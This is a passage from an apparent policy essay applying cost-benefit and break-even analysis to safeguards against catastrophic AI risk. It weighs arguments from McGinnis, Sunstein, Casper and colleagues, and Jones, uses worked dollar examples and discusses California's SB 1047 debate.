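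McGinnis's point about identifying dangerous research is stronger. If regulators can't tell safe projects from dangerous ones, a rule against dangerous research will delay many harmless projects and stop few harmful ones. This objection applies less to a rule that requires tests of finished models, because testers can check what a model does without knowing which line of research made it dangerous. The claim that the danger is not imminent is less plausible now, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2022 and many specialists expect a serious risk by 2030.

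The argument about rogue countries is about substitutes, so an agency can account for it by lowering its estimate of how much the safeguard reduces risk. If the safeguard would remove 0.4 points of risk but foreign developers would restore half of that, the net reduction is 0.2 points, which is worth $24 billion in the worked example. A safeguard costing $30 billion would then fail the cost-benefit test. Evidence on foreign developers' progress can help show whether they would restore half of the risk or a tenth.

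Subsidies are a reasonable alternative, and the circular would require the agency to consider them. Suppose a $3 billion research program lowers the risk by 0.05 points and the $30 billion safeguard lowers it by 0.3. The program costs $6 billion for each tenth of a point and the safeguard costs $10 billion. Since a tenth of a point is worth $12 billion in the example, both are worthwhile if their effects are additive. McGinnis gives no such estimate for subsidies, whose effect also depends on developers adopting the safer methods researchers find.

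McGinnis (2010) argues in *Accelerating AI* that AI could help people foresee dangers from other technologies, so delaying it might make other catastrophes more likely. An agency could count this benefit the same way it counts the main risk. If AI would lower the yearly probability of another disaster of the same size by 0.05 percentage points, losing that benefit for a year would cost $6 billion. The safeguard would then have to lower AI risk by 0.30 percentage points instead of 0.25. McGinnis's claim needs the same support as any other, including an account of which dangers AI would detect and whether governments would act on the warnings.

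### A margin of safety and the burden of proof

Sunstein, who promoted break-even analysis to discipline agencies, has also argued for extra caution about catastrophes. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he attacked strong versions of the *precautionary principle*, the idea that regulators should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious harm. He argued that a strong version would forbid both acting and not acting, since both carry risks. But he made an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, he argued, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense," and regulators need less evidence that the harm is likely.

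Druzin and colleagues rely on this exception to argue that international law obliges countries to regulate AI. They add that, for catastrophic risks, Sunstein calls only for choosing the cheapest effective measures, not for cost-benefit analysis. That is hard to reconcile with his later work, in which he compares costs with benefits for terrorist attacks and financial crises. It makes more sense to treat the margin of safety as an adjustment to the comparison of costs and benefits.

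In the worked example, a safeguard that removes 0.2 points of risk has an expected benefit of $24 billion, which is $6 billion less than its cost. An agency willing to pay 25% more than the expected benefit would adopt it. An agency willing to pay double would adopt a safeguard that removed only 0.125 points at the same cost. Sunstein doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and an unspecified margin could justify almost anything. If the agency publishes the percentage, critics can at least argue about it. Under the 2003 circular, the agency would also have to explain why it was departing from the usual assumption that society is indifferent to risk.

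Opponents of a safeguard could also ask for a margin of safety if delaying AI made a deadly pandemic more likely, because the pandemic, too, would be a catastrophe of unknown probability. Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle would then apply to his own exception. The agency would have to compare the evidence for the two catastrophes, which the margin was supposed to make less necessary.

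Druzin and colleagues go further than Sunstein by shifting the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a product is safe before selling it. They acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential harms. Few useful products could meet that standard. For example, even after a trial with 106,000 women, nobody yet knows how AI affects deaths from breast cancer.

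McGinnis's position puts the burden of proof on regulators, who would have to wait until they knew more. In a cost-benefit analysis, the agency can decide without proof either way. Suppose it thinks the safeguard is equally likely to remove one point of risk, a benefit of $120 billion, or none. The expected benefit is $60 billion, so the $30 billion safeguard is worth adopting. If the agency thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the safeguard works, the expected benefit falls to $12 billion and the agency should reject it.

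A better reason to ask more of developers is that they have the information. Druzin and colleagues cite Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who made this argument about French nuclear tests in a 1995 dissent. An AI company knows its own test results, release schedule and research plans. An agency could reasonably require the company to produce these, along with evidence for any delay it complains about, and then weigh the costs and benefits without a presumption for either side.

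### Acting before there is much evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warn that demanding too much evidence can prevent people from ever collecting it. They argue that existing evidence favors effects that are easy to measure and have happened before. Companies also disclose their problems selectively, and they employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI.

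One of their examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. The successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings, but nine safe flights are weak evidence about the risk of a rare failure. Even if every flight had a 28% chance of ending in disaster, nine in a row would be safe about one time in twenty. A record of AI models released without a catastrophe is similarly weak evidence that the next, more capable one is safe.

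But the *Challenger* example also shows that there can be evidence of a danger before the disaster. An analyst who took the warnings seriously would have recognized the danger without seeing an explosion. Circular A-4 lets agencies use this kind of evidence and doesn't limit them to harms that have already occurred.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show how often such calls are mistaken, because it leaves out cases in which people feared a new technology and the harm never came. Researchers had also collected a good deal of direct evidence against tobacco while the industry was denying it, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is still mostly indirect.

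Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is the distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is substantive, while a duty to register models or report accidents is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that substantive rules need careful cost-benefit analysis and that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. But they think thin evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

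Agencies can express this as option value, the gain from learning before deciding. Suppose the $30 billion safeguard removes either 0.4 points of risk, worth $48 billion, or none, with equal probability. Its expected benefit is $24 billion, so the agency should reject it. Now suppose a reporting rule would first reveal which is true. The agency would adopt the safeguard only if it works, gaining $18 billion half the time, or $9 billion on average. Even if the reports had only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, they would be worth $900 million, far more than the paperwork would cost.

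This is a stronger argument for reporting rules than a break-even calculation, which almost any cheap rule would pass. Under this argument, the reports have value only if they could change the agency's decision, so the agency should say in advance which results would lead it to adopt the safeguard and which would lead it to reject it.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat all process rules as cheap. Some of their 15 goals, such as a government register of models, would cost little. But they also want outside experts to assess the risks of the most advanced systems. If developers had to wait for that assessment before releasing a model, patients and other users would get its benefits later, and the agency would have to count that loss even though the rule was about process.

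Advocates of evidence-based policy may be closer to this position than the argument suggests. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who would require strong evidence for "highly committal policy" in particular. Break-even analysis has a similar requirement. In the worked example, a $300 million measure has to remove 0.0025 points of risk and a $300 billion one has to remove 2.5, so the agency needs much stronger evidence to defend the more expensive measure.

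### Whether equal standards are fair to both sides

OMB tells agencies to apply the same standards of evidence to benefits and costs. But if agencies count only what someone has measured, even a standard applied equally will favor AI's immediate benefits over the prevention of disasters, because doctors can run trials of AI tools but nobody can run a trial of a catastrophe.

The same standard would also weaken some claims against safeguards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. There are also no past data on the cures that such a system would find, so anyone who accepts this objection has to give up large estimates of both the risks and the benefits.

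Suppose, in the worked example, that the agency's best estimates are a 0.5-point reduction in risk, worth $60 billion, and a 5% chance of losing $1 trillion, worth $50 billion. The safeguard's net benefit depends on which of these speculative effects the agency counts:

| Effects that the agency counts, besides the documented $30 billion cost | Net benefit of the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Neither | −$30 billion |
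| Lower risk of catastrophe only | $30 billion |
| Lost discoveries only | −$80 billion |
| Both | −$20 billion |

Only counting both uses all of the agency's information. Counting neither also treats the two sides alike, but it gives the right answer here only by coincidence. If the chance of losing the discoveries were 1% instead of 5%, counting both would give a net benefit of $20 billion, while counting neither would still give a loss of $30 billion. To apply an equal standard, the agency therefore has to ask the same questions about both sides and represent weak evidence with a wide range instead of a zero.

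California's debate over a 2024 bill, SB 1047, shows how people can hold claims about AI's risks and benefits to different standards of proof. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that it would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The California Chamber of Commerce said that the bill would "inevitably" discourage innovation. The industry groups apparently expected the bill's supporters to prove the risk of disaster, but saw no need to prove their own forecast about innovation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, calling for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

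Supporters of the bill could be just as selective. A legislative analysis described the bill's purpose as preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". If supporters could cite the dangers of such models, opponents could cite the benefits too.

Treating catastrophic risks differently from benefits could be justified because evidence about a catastrophe may come only when it is too late. Evidence about benefits accumulates as people use AI, and a government that finds it has been too cautious can relax the rule. The option value of waiting supports a short delay with good tests better than a permanent ban, which would also stop people from learning what AI can safely do.

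### Small changes and transformative ones

Economists designed the circular's methods for rules that change a small part of the economy. Advanced AI might change nearly all of it, so an analyst could reasonably ask whether the methods still work.

Willingness to pay to avoid a risk of death can't keep growing in proportion to the risk, because people run out of money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) points out that if the value of a statistical life is $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's economic output per person. For a 10% risk the figure is $1 million, which most people do not have.

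Behavior during the pandemic suggests that the formula gives too high a figure even for smaller risks. Jones estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of its GDP on a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The formula would have justified spending $30,000 per person, at least seven times as much. The comparison is rough, since the spending removed only part of the risk and fear of the virus would have reduced economic activity anyway.

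Very large benefits cause a similar problem. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so if AI makes everyone rich, the later dollars in a trillion-dollar gain are worth less than the first. Under OMB's 2023 formula for risk aversion, with its default value of 1.4, a tenfold rise in someone's income is worth only about 1.5 times their present income, although it adds nine times that income in dollars. Even an unlimited rise would be worth only 2.5 times their present income.

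This helps explain a result from another paper by Jones, *The AI Dilemma*. As the newsletter post *AI acceleration* summarizes it, even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra dollars do. A claim about cures is therefore a stronger argument against a safeguard than a claim about economic growth of the same dollar value, if the evidence is equally good.

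These problems are less serious for most safeguards than they first appear, because the agency only has to value the change the safeguard makes. In the worked example, lowering the probability of a million deaths by 0.25 percentage points reduces each American's risk of death by about 8 in a million, far less than the one in a thousand in Shulman and Thornley's calculation. At $12 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth about $91 per person. A delay of a few months also changes AI's benefits only slightly, even if AI goes on to transform medicine.

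The methods don't work well when the measure being assessed is transformative. An indefinite halt to AI research could forgo most of the technology's benefits, and a safeguard that cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% would change everyone's chance of survival. If an agency valued either one by multiplying today's prices by enormous quantities, the resulting figure would mean little. The agency could still report the deaths, years of life and probabilities on each side, and leave the choice to Congress.
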